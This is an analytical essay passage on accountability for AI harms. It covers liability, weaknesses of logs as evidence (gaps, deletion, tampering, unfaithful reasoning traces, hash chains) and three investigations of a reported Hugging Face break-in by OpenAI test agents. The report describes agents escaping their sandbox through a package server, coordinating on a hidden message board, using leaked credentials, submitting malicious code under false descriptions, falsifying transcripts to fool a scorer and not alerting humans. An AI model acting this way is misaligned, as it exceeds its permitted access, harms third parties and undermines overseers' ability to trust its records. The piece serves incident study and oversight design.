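If nobody can tell which change caused a harm, one response is to hold the developer responsible for the whole product. The developer is often the richest company in the chain and supplies the part that the others can't inspect. Cobbe and colleagues stress that large providers depend little on any one customer, while a customer may depend on the provider for its entire product. Providers can therefore impose contracts that let them keep control and disclaim responsibility for the results. A fault in one provider's model can also spread to every product built on it.

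In 2023, Cobbe and colleagues criticised the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. In their reading, a company that used an AI service for a purpose the provider hadn't intended could become legally responsible for how another company had trained and tested the underlying model. The company using the service could not comply, because it had no access to the training, while the company that trained the model would face no obligations. They argue that typically no single actor has overall control, and that accountability should follow what each company does rather than fall entirely on the developer.

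On Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new research, a review of their paper notes that the problem of "many hands" has already led to arguments for strict liability and enterprise liability. Strict liability means a victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, and enterprise liability lets a court treat several companies as one venture. Either could spare the pharmacy customer some of the work of finding out what went wrong inside the assistant, though he would still have to show that the assistant harmed him.

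The opposing view is that the company that controls a change should answer for its effects. European data protection law has moved partly in this direction. According to Cobbe and colleagues, the EU's Court of Justice has held that several organisations can share responsibility for a chain of data processing, but that each is typically not responsible for the steps it doesn't influence. This approach seems fairer to the developer of a downloadable model, who can't supervise how others fine-tune it, and it gives the vendor a reason to test its own changes.

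A simple version of this rule is hard to apply to the pharmacy experiment, because neither change did much damage alone. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a risk may come from the interaction of several companies' technologies and may not appear until somebody uses the finished system. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm, without reducing the responsibility of the regulated business that uses the system.

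By those criteria, the vendor bears the most responsibility in the invented case, because it fine-tuned the model, connected it to the database and could have tested the two together. The pharmacy would share the responsibility if it had rearranged its database without telling the vendor. The case against the developer is weak, unless it sold the fine-tuning service and knew that such training could make the model less cautious but didn't warn its customers.

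A vendor that never tests its finished product will know less about the risks than one that tests it thoroughly, and it should not benefit from that ignorance. It is therefore better to judge vendors by what they could reasonably have found out than by what they knew.

Allocating responsibility by control also requires more evidence than holding the developer liable for everything. The daughter would have to show who changed what, and when. To show that the changes mattered, she would need something like the regulator's four-way replay, which she can't do if the vendor has deleted its old model. Strict liability for the developer would avoid much of that difficulty, but it would make a company whose own model made no errors in 400 runs pay for a fault that appeared only after two other companies made changes.

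## Why do logs fail as evidence?

The daughter, a regulator or a court would depend mostly on activity logs to show who changed what. But a log contains only what a programmer set the software to record, and the company under investigation usually controls both the software and the log. Even an honest company may never have recorded the entry it needs, or may have already deleted it.

### Events that nobody recorded

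Companies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant with the EchoLeak flaw, can check an audit log of the files it opens for their employees. In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio noticed that if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file and not link to it, the log would not show that Copilot had opened the file (*Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*). heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty entry rather than a missing one. Either way, an employee could have read confidential files through Copilot without leaving a usable record.

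Microsoft fixed the flaw in August and rated it "important". It told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers, so a company that had relied on the log had no reason to doubt it. Korman later learned that another researcher, Michael Bargury, had reported the same problem a year earlier.

Pistachio sells security products and may benefit from the alarm, but Microsoft's repair supports the central claim. The number of missing entries is less clear. Korman says he found the problem by accident, which would suggest it was common, but he could not show the original chat because Copilot had cut it short in his chat history.

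The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in a public monitor, classes the flaw as an AI incident although nobody had described a specific harm. A company would normally look for harm in the audit log, but the flaw left entries out of it, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no harm occurred. Unless Microsoft kept some other record of what Copilot retrieved, nobody can restore the missing entries.

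### Records with gaps

A log with a few entries missing can mislead more than an empty one, because a reader may assume it is complete. Datadog Security Labs found that changes to certain settings in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not appear in the activity log, although Microsoft's documentation listed them as logged. An investigator checking who had changed an agent before an incident could have found other changes in the log but not the relevant one.

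SWE-agent, a widely used program that runs a language model as a coding agent, has a similar gap. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, kept their own record of the messages between the model and SWE-agent and compared it with the log that SWE-agent saved. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and requested a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, rejected replies were missing from the logs of 19 of 28 runs.

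The refused calls never ran, so the logs were accurate about what SWE-agent did. But they did not show part of what the model had tried to do, which would matter to an investigator who suspected that the model had first attempted something dangerous. Among 365 unaltered logs from five programs, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

A company may also leave entries out on purpose, by storing a random sample of events to save space. Suppose it keeps each event with probability *p*, independently of the others, and an incident consists of *k* events. Then:

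chance that some trace survives = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

chance that a complete record survives = *p*ᵏ

The father's wrong dose might involve five events: his question, the database search, the entry it returned, the model's answer and the filter check that let the answer through. If the vendor keeps one event in ten, it will have a record of at least one of the five about 41% of the time, and of all five 0.001% of the time, or once in 100,000 such incidents.

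| Share of events kept | Events in the incident | Some trace | Complete record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 5 | 97% | 3% |
| 90% | 5 | 99.999% | 59% |
| 90% | 20 | Almost 100% | 12% |
| 99% | 20 | Almost 100% | 82% |

If a system logs one event in ten, any trace that survives is a single event about four times out of five. If that event were the wrong answer, it would confirm the father's account but not explain the error.

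The vendor could instead decide at random, once per conversation, whether to keep all five events or none. This would take the same storage on average, but only one incident in ten would have a complete record, and the rest would have no record at all. If the vendor can afford the storage, a better plan is to keep everything for a few weeks and delete some of the entries only after complaints have had time to arrive.

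The formulas also assume that log entries are lost independently of one another. But an overloaded server may lose a whole minute of entries at once, and the AI system may be more likely to fail during that minute.

### Records that companies delete

Under its standard terms, Anthropic deletes the text that business customers send through its API, and the model's answers, within 30 days, but it can keep them longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law (*How long do you store my organization's data?*). OpenAI also keeps API data for up to 30 days by default.

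The period starts when the user types a message, not when somebody notices the harm. If the father fell ill after ten days, his daughter needed a week to find out who had built the assistant, and the vendor took two weeks to answer her, 31 days would have passed. The bromide patient used his salt substitute for three months before he went to hospital.

Some customers have a zero data retention agreement. In Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company promises these customers not to store prompts or answers once it has returned the answer. It still keeps the results of its automated safety checks, according to another Anthropic page, and it may store content to comply with the law or combat misuse. (The first of these pages also indicates that Anthropic keeps no conversation content by default for most models, which is hard to square with the 30 days in its standard terms. A customer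 would have to ask which applies.)

An agreement of this kind does not cover every service or model. In early December 2026, the main rules for customers who had one were:

| Service or model | What Anthropic keeps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary API requests | No prompts or answers, with the exceptions above |
| Requests that the customer submits in batches | Data for 29 days |
| Uploaded files | The files, until the customer deletes them or they expire |
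| Claude Fable 5.2 and other "Covered Models" | Prompts and answers for 30 days, which the customer must normally accept to use the model |
| Covered Models under "Enterprise Frontier Safeguards" | No prompts or answers for eligible features; sealed safety data goes to the customer's own storage |

In June 2026, Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) says the company did so because some attacks become visible only when its systems can compare many requests. The rule is therefore meant to detect misuse, not to explain accidents. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. Reviewers can read them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags one.

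A zero data retention agreement binds only the provider, so the vendor can still keep its own log. Experts can sometimes recover deleted data, as they did from a crashed car in one lawsuit, but they can't recover a conversation that neither company stored.

The case for deleting logs is nevertheless strong. The pharmacy's log would reveal its customers' illnesses, and deleting it would prevent later theft. Removing the names may not be enough, since Sidhu and colleagues point to research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data.

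Ezell and colleagues try to accommodate both concerns by proposing that companies keep complete logs for a limited period and extend that period if an investigation becomes necessary. Companies would keep logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent can make purchases from a user's accounts. Incident reports could contain redacted logs.

These measures help, but redaction can remove evidence of the cause along with identifying details. If the assistant gave the wrong dose because the father had mentioned another medicine, deleting that mention to protect his privacy would also delete the explanation. Longer storage for riskier uses would presumably cover the pharmacy, but people have particularly good reasons to want their medical conversations deleted. Keeping logs longer after a report affects few people and is the easiest measure to justify,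 but it works only if the report arrives before the logs are deleted.

Encryption can reduce the conflict between giving investigators evidence and keeping other records private. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a recorder that encrypts each event with its own key, so a company can give an investigator the keys to three events out of a thousand and keep the rest private. The recorder derives these keys from a batch key. If a court orders the company to hand over the batch key, the investigator can read every event in that batch.

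### Records that do not fit together

An investigator may miss relevant entries even if every company has kept its log. When Copilot opens a file for an employee, Microsoft's audit log should show a Copilot interaction, not an ordinary file access. Korman considers this correct, since the employee did not open the file directly. But anyone who searches only for ordinary file accesses will miss the entry.

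Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much a consistent log structure helps. They planted failures in simulated agent logs and searched for the safety check that had examined a destructive command. A text search returned 79 entries, of which one was correct. When the log had a separate field for safety checks, the search returned only the correct entry. The researchers chose the searches themselves and compared their design with plain text, not with a commercial logging product, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

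Differences in format mostly just take some work to resolve. Dai and colleagues worked with logs in five formats and needed only 15 to 26 lines of code to divide each into comparable parts. Missing identifiers are a more serious problem. If the vendor's log uses session numbers and the developer's log uses request numbers, the investigator needs a record of which request belonged to which session. Without one, they have to match entries by time and wording, which would work for an unusual question but not for one that 50 customers asked the same morning.

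### Records that somebody has altered

Anyone who can write to a log may be able to change it after an incident, and a company facing a lawsuit has a motive to do so. AI agents have falsified records, including some of the transcripts from the Hugging Face break-in.

Even careful readers often fail to notice that a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues took 115 logs and removed, changed or added one passage in a copy of each. They then showed the originals and the copies, one at a time, to language models and to people. Claude Sonnet 5 called 49% of the altered copies altered, but also 5% of the originals. A majority of three human readers called 37% of the altered copies altered, and 10% of the originals. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model could not pick them out in a side-by-side comparison, so clumsier changes would be easier to notice.

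In an archive where one log in 100 was false, only about 9% of the logs that Claude flagged would actually be false.

### Accurate records that mislead

A log can be complete and unaltered and still be misleading. A reasoning trace, for example, is text that the model generates, and it may leave out whatever determined the answer.

To test whether a model's reasoning trace shows what influenced its answer, researchers often add a hint to the question, such as a remark that favours one of the possible answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment summarised in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models' traces mentioned reliance on the hint less than 20% of the time.

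*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal activity of nine models to estimate when each had settled on an answer, and compared this with when its reasoning trace reached one. The two times often differed, most commonly because the model kept writing out reasoning after it had settled. The models were fairly small, and the internal measure is itself an estimate.

Asking the model to explain itself afterwards doesn't solve the problem. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that when the reasoning in the trace influenced the answer, models failed to acknowledge it.

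Traces are still useful. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work in which the written reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. A model may be able to answer a quiz question without writing anything down, but an agent that works for hours probably has to write out its plans to follow them, so its trace may be more informative than the hint experiments suggest. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that a model can appear faithful and still omit a key factor from its reasoning.

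An investigator should use a trace to find possible explanations, then test them. If the father's trace contained "10 mg daily" where the database entry has "10 mg weekly", the investigator could correct that line and resample the rest of the run, much as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, to see whether the answer changes.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning traces out of their recorder. Traces vary between providers and can expose private information or trade secrets, and a provider's contract may forbid customers from logging them. These are good reasons for caution, but leaving traces out would deprive investigators of too much evidence. Without them, Anthropic could not have noticed that its models kept describing real systems as part of a simulation.

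A log entry for a command shows only that the agent issued it. The command may have failed, or another program may have blocked it. If the pharmacy's assistant logged an order for 30 tablets, the investigator would need the pharmacy's dispensing records to find out whether anybody filled it. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues record separately what the model proposed, what the software ran and what changed as a result.

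The logged result can be wrong too. Dai and colleagues built a test in which a failed software check appeared as a pass, both in the log and in the text the model received. A record of the model's messages could not reveal this, because the messages contained the same error. But the researchers had also recorded exit codes, the numbers programs return to the operating system to indicate success or failure, and these revealed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred.

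### What a hash chain can prove

A company can use a hash chain to make later changes to a log detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text gives a different fingerprint. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed permission system for agents, also includes the entry's number in the sequence, which helps reveal gaps.

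A log of the father's conversation might have three entries. (These fingerprints are invented, and real ones are much longer.)

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer asks for his dose | 0000 | 4f1c |
| 2 | Database returns "10 mg weekly" | 4f1c | a93b |
| 3 | Assistant answers "10 mg daily" | a93b | 07de |

Suppose the vendor wants to blame the pharmacy's database, so it changes entry 2 to "10 mg daily". The new content has the fingerprint c250, and anybody who recalculates it will see that it doesn't match the stored a93b. If the vendor replaces the stored fingerprint as well, entry 3 no longer matches entry 2, because it still lists a93b as the previous fingerprint. The vendor could then update entry 3 too, which would change that entry's fingerprint from 07de to e81a. The chain would be consistent again, and nothing in the log would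 reveal the change.

A copy of the log's final fingerprint held outside the company would reveal the change. If the vendor had sent the fingerprint 07de to the pharmacy on the day of the conversation, the pharmacy could see that the chain now ends in e81a. It would not need a copy of the conversation. Without an outside copy of the fingerprint, people still have to trust the company that runs the log, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out.

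Bindschaedler and colleagues tested both arrangements on a simulated log of 10,000 events. They edited or deleted an entry at each of ten positions. The chain alone exposed the change at every position except the last, because no later entry depends on the final one. It also failed to expose any of ten internally consistent alternative versions of the log, while fingerprints stored outside the company exposed all ten.

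The researchers stored the fingerprints on a public blockchain, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. A timestamping service or a regulator could hold them instead. The protection begins only when a fingerprint leaves the company, so a vendor that sends one every evening can rewrite that day's entries until then.

The aiAuthZ design erases the private content of old log entries but keeps their fingerprints, so the chain still passes its checks. An investigator could then confirm that a conversation took place at a certain time, but not what the father asked.

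A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the vendor's software had recorded "10 mg daily" from the start, the chain would protect the false entry just as well as a true one. Dai and colleagues demonstrated this with the coding agent aider. They added a hash chain to its log, then made the software omit the model's reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed its checks in all 28 runs.

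Fingerprints and signatures cannot show that a log is complete. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves this by comparing two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two emails with permission and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email without permission and does not log it. The two logs have the same contents, fingerprints and signatures, so no test of the log alone can reveal whether the agent sent the third email.

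### How independent records support each other

An investigator can find the third email only in a record that the agent did not write. Zhao illustrates this with an invented company whose agent emails documents to outsiders under a rule that a person must approve each email. The agent logs what it sends, a permission server logs the approvals and a mail gateway logs the deliveries. For one email, the server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, the agent recorded sending it at 10:02:14 and the gateway recorded delivery at 10:02:15. All three records show the same recipient and the same fingerprint for the attachment, which is strong evidence that the agent followed the rule.

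In another part of the example, the agent's signed log passes its checks and lists three emails, but the gateway lists four from the same account. The log may be incomplete, or a person may have used the account, so an investigator would need further evidence of who sent the extra email. For another email, the permission server's log for the relevant hour has disappeared. Nobody can tell whether a person approved that email, and it would be wrong to report that nobody did.

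Disproving a claim about an agent is easier than confirming it. If the approval log is complete, one unapproved email disproves the claim that a person approves every email. To confirm the claim, the company needs a record that would have captured every exception.

Dai and colleagues tried a version of this with real agents. Software outside the agents' scaffolding recorded every message to and from the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Comparing this record with the scaffolding's own logs exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The researchers set the comparison rules before running the agents, so they could not have fitted the rules to the results. However, the tasks were short, lasting seven minutes at most.

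A company that controls both the agent's log and the outside record could falsify both. The researchers therefore obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls to the model, which matched the outside record exactly. Such checks are not yet standard. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider can verify without trusting the framework. The team used language models to read the code, but two models from different companies reached the same conclusion.

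Two records support each other only if they have separate origins. If the pharmacy's dashboard takes its data from the vendor's log, the two will agree even when the log is wrong. Language models are poor at judging whether evidence is independent. Dai and colleagues asked three models which parts of their evidence were supported by something other than the agent's own words, and the models overestimated the share by 18 to 55 percentage points.

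In the father's case, the developer's copy of the conversation would be a natural check on the vendor's log, but under zero data retention that copy normally wouldn't exist. The pharmacy may still have a backup of its database from that day, and the father may have a screenshot of the answer. If the backup shows "weekly" and the screenshot shows "daily", the error arose somewhere inside the assistant, and his daughter can know that without trusting the vendor's log.

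## What did three investigations of the Hugging Face break-in each find?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small team of invited outsiders each investigated, and each had evidence that at least one of the others lacked.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone without open access to the internet. On 8 July, agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal server that supplied their software packages, and they used the same server to reach the internet. They found login credentials online that Hugging Face users had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they took control of parts of Hugging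 Face's production systems.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. On 20 July it learned that the agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI told the public the next day.

### What the victim could reconstruct

When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had more than 17,000 recorded events. It knew how the intruder had got in and that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the break-in, but not whose system it was. It suggested that the model might be a commercial one that somebody had manipulated into ignoring its safeguards, or a downloadable one without restrictions. Neither guess was right, because about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

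Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. According to Hugging Face, the analysis then took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face published a full timeline on 27 July, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length. The timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents had used a server outside both companies as a base. While stopping the attack, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that server, and it then matched them with records from its own platform.

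Hugging Face could see much more of the agents' activity because it recovered some of their logs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts of the agents' actions, including 3,779 on 9 July, two days before they got into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face's own records would probably have shown little of that day's activity. The count is a minimum, since the recovered logs were incomplete and Hugging Face could not decipher everything in them. It relied on OpenAI's account of the agents' escape from the test.

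Fortune (2026) reported that most of the 17,600 actions failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, noticed that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they used a setting that only simulates the result. He concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The use of this setting is good evidence that the agents avoided some kinds of damage, but a list of commands can't show why they did so.

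Hugging Face also had to infer the purpose of the break-in, and concluded that the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions. Its timeline refers to "the agent", although about 700 agents took part. Many worked through the same outside server, which may have made them hard to tell apart.

### How the two companies matched their records

OpenAI had transcripts of its agents' runs but did not know they had anything to do with Hugging Face. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert that gave no indication of a link to Hugging Face led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents had gained control of part of the company's own research systems.

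The connection between the two incidents emerged on 20 July. According to OpenAI, its staff found credentials for Hugging Face while examining files that the agents had stored in an account with another company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that it had already cancelled two during its own response to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that this was when OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same.

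The matching credentials alone did not prove the connection, because some of those the agents used had been public and two unrelated intruders could have found them. But Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation. Together, the three matches made a coincidence very unlikely.

Hugging Face therefore had a record containing the name of an OpenAI server, though OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found it or whether anyone there recognised the name before 20 July. The evidence of who was responsible survived, but each company held only part of it and did not know what the other had. A wrong guess in the meantime could have had serious consequences. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security, that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

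### What OpenAI's report added

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gave new details of the damage, including that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (programs that process datasets) and downloaded four of its private code repositories. More importantly, it listed warnings that OpenAI had received before the attack.

In May, agents in training runs began leaving notes on the package server, using it as a message board. By about 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent doing this and had also seen forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the server, and the next day staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI replaced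 the server, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents set up a new message board the next day.

OpenAI says that in early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or its significance. Some OpenAI staff had known about the board for weeks. No one could have learned this from Hugging Face's logs or the agents' transcripts, because it concerns what OpenAI's employees told one another.

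OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But it is reviewing its handling of such warnings separately, so its report does not explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI left the most important questions mostly unanswered and showed little self-reflection about its decisions and safety culture. The complaint about its decisions is fair, but OpenAI did volunteer the embarrassing advice of 27 June, which an outsider would have found very hard to discover.

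The report also contains a clue about the cause. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and some of that training took place while the first message board existed. The model may therefore have learned to look for message boards. Testing this would require the training records and probably new training experiments, which only OpenAI could carry out or authorise.

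### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR, the evaluation organisation, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of their investigation in unusual detail.

The team agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, their collaboration, any concealment, and whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the message boards in May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The team was not to assess how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, or how OpenAI had investigated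 and repaired the problem.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited quotations from the agents' reasoning traces to 30, so the team had to paraphrase some of the more than 100 passages in its private version. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the team changed some of its structure, emphasis and tone in response. The published report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text says so.

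The team took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but could not search the company's systems itself.

It also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the kind of resampling that Anthropic had used to test explanations of Mythos 5's behaviour. OpenAI still has the model, so it could still allow such experiments.

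### What changed as access widened

OpenAI and the team had planned a single two-day visit. OpenAI then invited the team back twice, and each visit changed what the team could conclude.

| Visit | Records available | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, later about 280; the full message board only late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 selected transcripts and the full message board | A better picture of the agents' reasoning, but doubt about how sophisticated their coordination was |
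| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, covering nearly all agents that used the board | Large joint projects, who had led them, and falsified transcripts |

OpenAI had selected the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much this selection missed, the team drew 100 random messages from the board, identified 15 about the attack on Hugging Face, and searched its transcripts for the agents that had written them. It found only three of the 15. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

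On 3 August, the team asked for broader data but offered to publish without it if the report disclosed the gap. OpenAI accepted because collecting everything would take much longer. On 12 August, after the coverage test, OpenAI invited the team back to examine a fuller set.

This time the team could trace 99 of 100 random messages to agents in its dataset, six of them only by inference. With one miss in 100, the 95% upper bound on the share of missing messages is nearly 5%. Many transcripts also had gaps, so the team estimates that it saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

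The fuller data showed that the agents had organised themselves far more than the team had been able to establish before. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent, whose name began with "PHASEONE", had sent hundreds of assignments to others. The team had thought the name referred to a stage in a project, and learned only on the third visit that it belonged to an agent. When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents were using the board, and more than 90% of them joined in.

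The team also found that many agents recognised that the attack was unethical or outside their task, but few changed their behaviour. Between three and six considered alerting a human, and none did. Hugging Face could see from its logs that the agents were cautious with destructive commands, but not that they had doubts about the attack.

Even the third visit left gaps. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. The team suspected that an external process had ended their runs but could not confirm it. It had also seen only one transcript from before OpenAI replaced the package server on 6 July. OpenAI told the team that the replacement had erased the earlier messages, but it also writes that it preserved the old server's storage the day before replacing it. If that copy contains the messages, they can still be read, though not by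 outsiders.

### Falsified transcripts and unreliable readers

Most worryingly for other investigators, the third visit also revealed that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries that the agents had created. These entries misstated what the agent had run or what the result was. An earlier search for deception had missed them.

The agents' reasoning traces suggest that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts and fail them if they had obtained the right answer by cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The team found no sign that the agents had falsified the transcripts to mislead human investigators.

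All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, so they do little to undermine the main account of the attack. But 7% is a minimum, because the search missed at least one known case and a skilful enough falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. The team argues that if agents had managed anything so ambitious, it would probably have found some partly successful attempts too. This is reasonable but only partly reassuring, because the search could have missed those attempts as well.

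Hugging Face's platform logs provide an independent check on requests that reached the company, but not on actions that took place entirely inside the agents' own test environment.

The transcripts were also too long for people to read. Many ran to several million tokens, and even at an average of one million, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all. The team therefore used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, for most of the analysis.

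These agents made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, one analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

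The team checked examples by hand but often had to defer to the analysis, and it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied. Perrigo (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that the researchers warned this dependence could weaken the investigation. Repeating the most important searches with another developer's model would partly address the problem. OpenAI could do this without sending confidential transcripts to a competitor by running a downloadable model, such as the GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used, on its own premises.

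### Where the three accounts differ

| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Its own systems and part of the agents' outside server | Its own systems, models and staff | Data that OpenAI supplied, and interviews |
| Main records | About 17,600 recovered actions | Transcripts, security alerts and server records | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files |
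| Strongest findings | What the intruders did and reached | Whose agents they were, and which warnings came first | How the agents cooperated, and that some transcripts were false |
| Main blind spots | The agents' identity and reasoning | Its own decisions, which it left to another review | Training, safeguards and events outside the chosen dates |

The three investigations differ most clearly on the agents' motive. Hugging Face thought the agents wanted the test's solutions, and OpenAI similarly writes that the agents inferred Hugging Face might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

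Their conclusion relies heavily on what the agents wrote in reasoning traces and messages, which may not reveal what drove them, but other evidence supports it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers their tasks required, so stealing a list of answers would have gained them little. ExploitGym's creators also estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, so those tasks have no legitimate solution to steal. The files taken from Hugging Face fit either motive, because benchmark data could help an agent find solutions or understand the scoring. Hugging Face could see which files the agents took but had much less evidence of what they hoped to learn.

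A smaller discrepancy concerns the credentials. OpenAI writes that on 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and shared them after checking that the accounts could make changes. Wijk and colleagues write that an agent found two working credentials that day and posted them. The reports may describe different discoveries, or the credentials may have been counted differently. Wijk's team did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope.

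### Were the terms too restrictive?

On 28 July, the day before it reached agreement with OpenAI, METR published its view of what such an investigation should cover. According to The Decoder, METR said a thorough investigation would establish, among other things, which safeguards were active. METR also wanted investigators to ask whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern and how it had arisen in training. The agreement left out both questions and the effectiveness of the safeguards, so the investigation fell short of METR's own standard.

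A more fundamental criticism is that an investigator who depends on a company's permission is not independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also says that some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, which could disqualify an accountant from auditing those companies. The essay is about Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators permanent access, but the point about revocable authority applies equally to OpenAI, which could have declined to invite the team back after the first visit.

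Wijk and colleagues themselves provide some evidence for the critics' view. They write that they knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They do not say which passages it affected, but they stand by their substantive claims.

They reply that OpenAI did not have to give them access. It brought them in during its own investigation, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied further data when they questioned the first selection. They call this an "excellent precedent" and want to give companies less reason to keep such incidents private. The result was unflattering to OpenAI, and Mowshowitz found it far more revealing than the company's own report.

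The reply is convincing on the agreed questions. The team checked whether its data was complete, disclosed the weaknesses of its methods and published findings that OpenAI had good reason to dislike. The choice of questions was probably a more serious restriction than the redactions. It kept the team from investigating why OpenAI let the June run continue and why it resumed testing in July. Hugging Face could not see those decisions either. Of the three, only OpenAI could explain them, and it also has the most at stake in the explanation.

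*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they do not meet the September pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. With that access, the team in August could have searched for the transcripts itself. Instead, it learned after two visits that it had seen less than a third of the relevant activity.

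## What happens when a company withholds or disputes the evidence?

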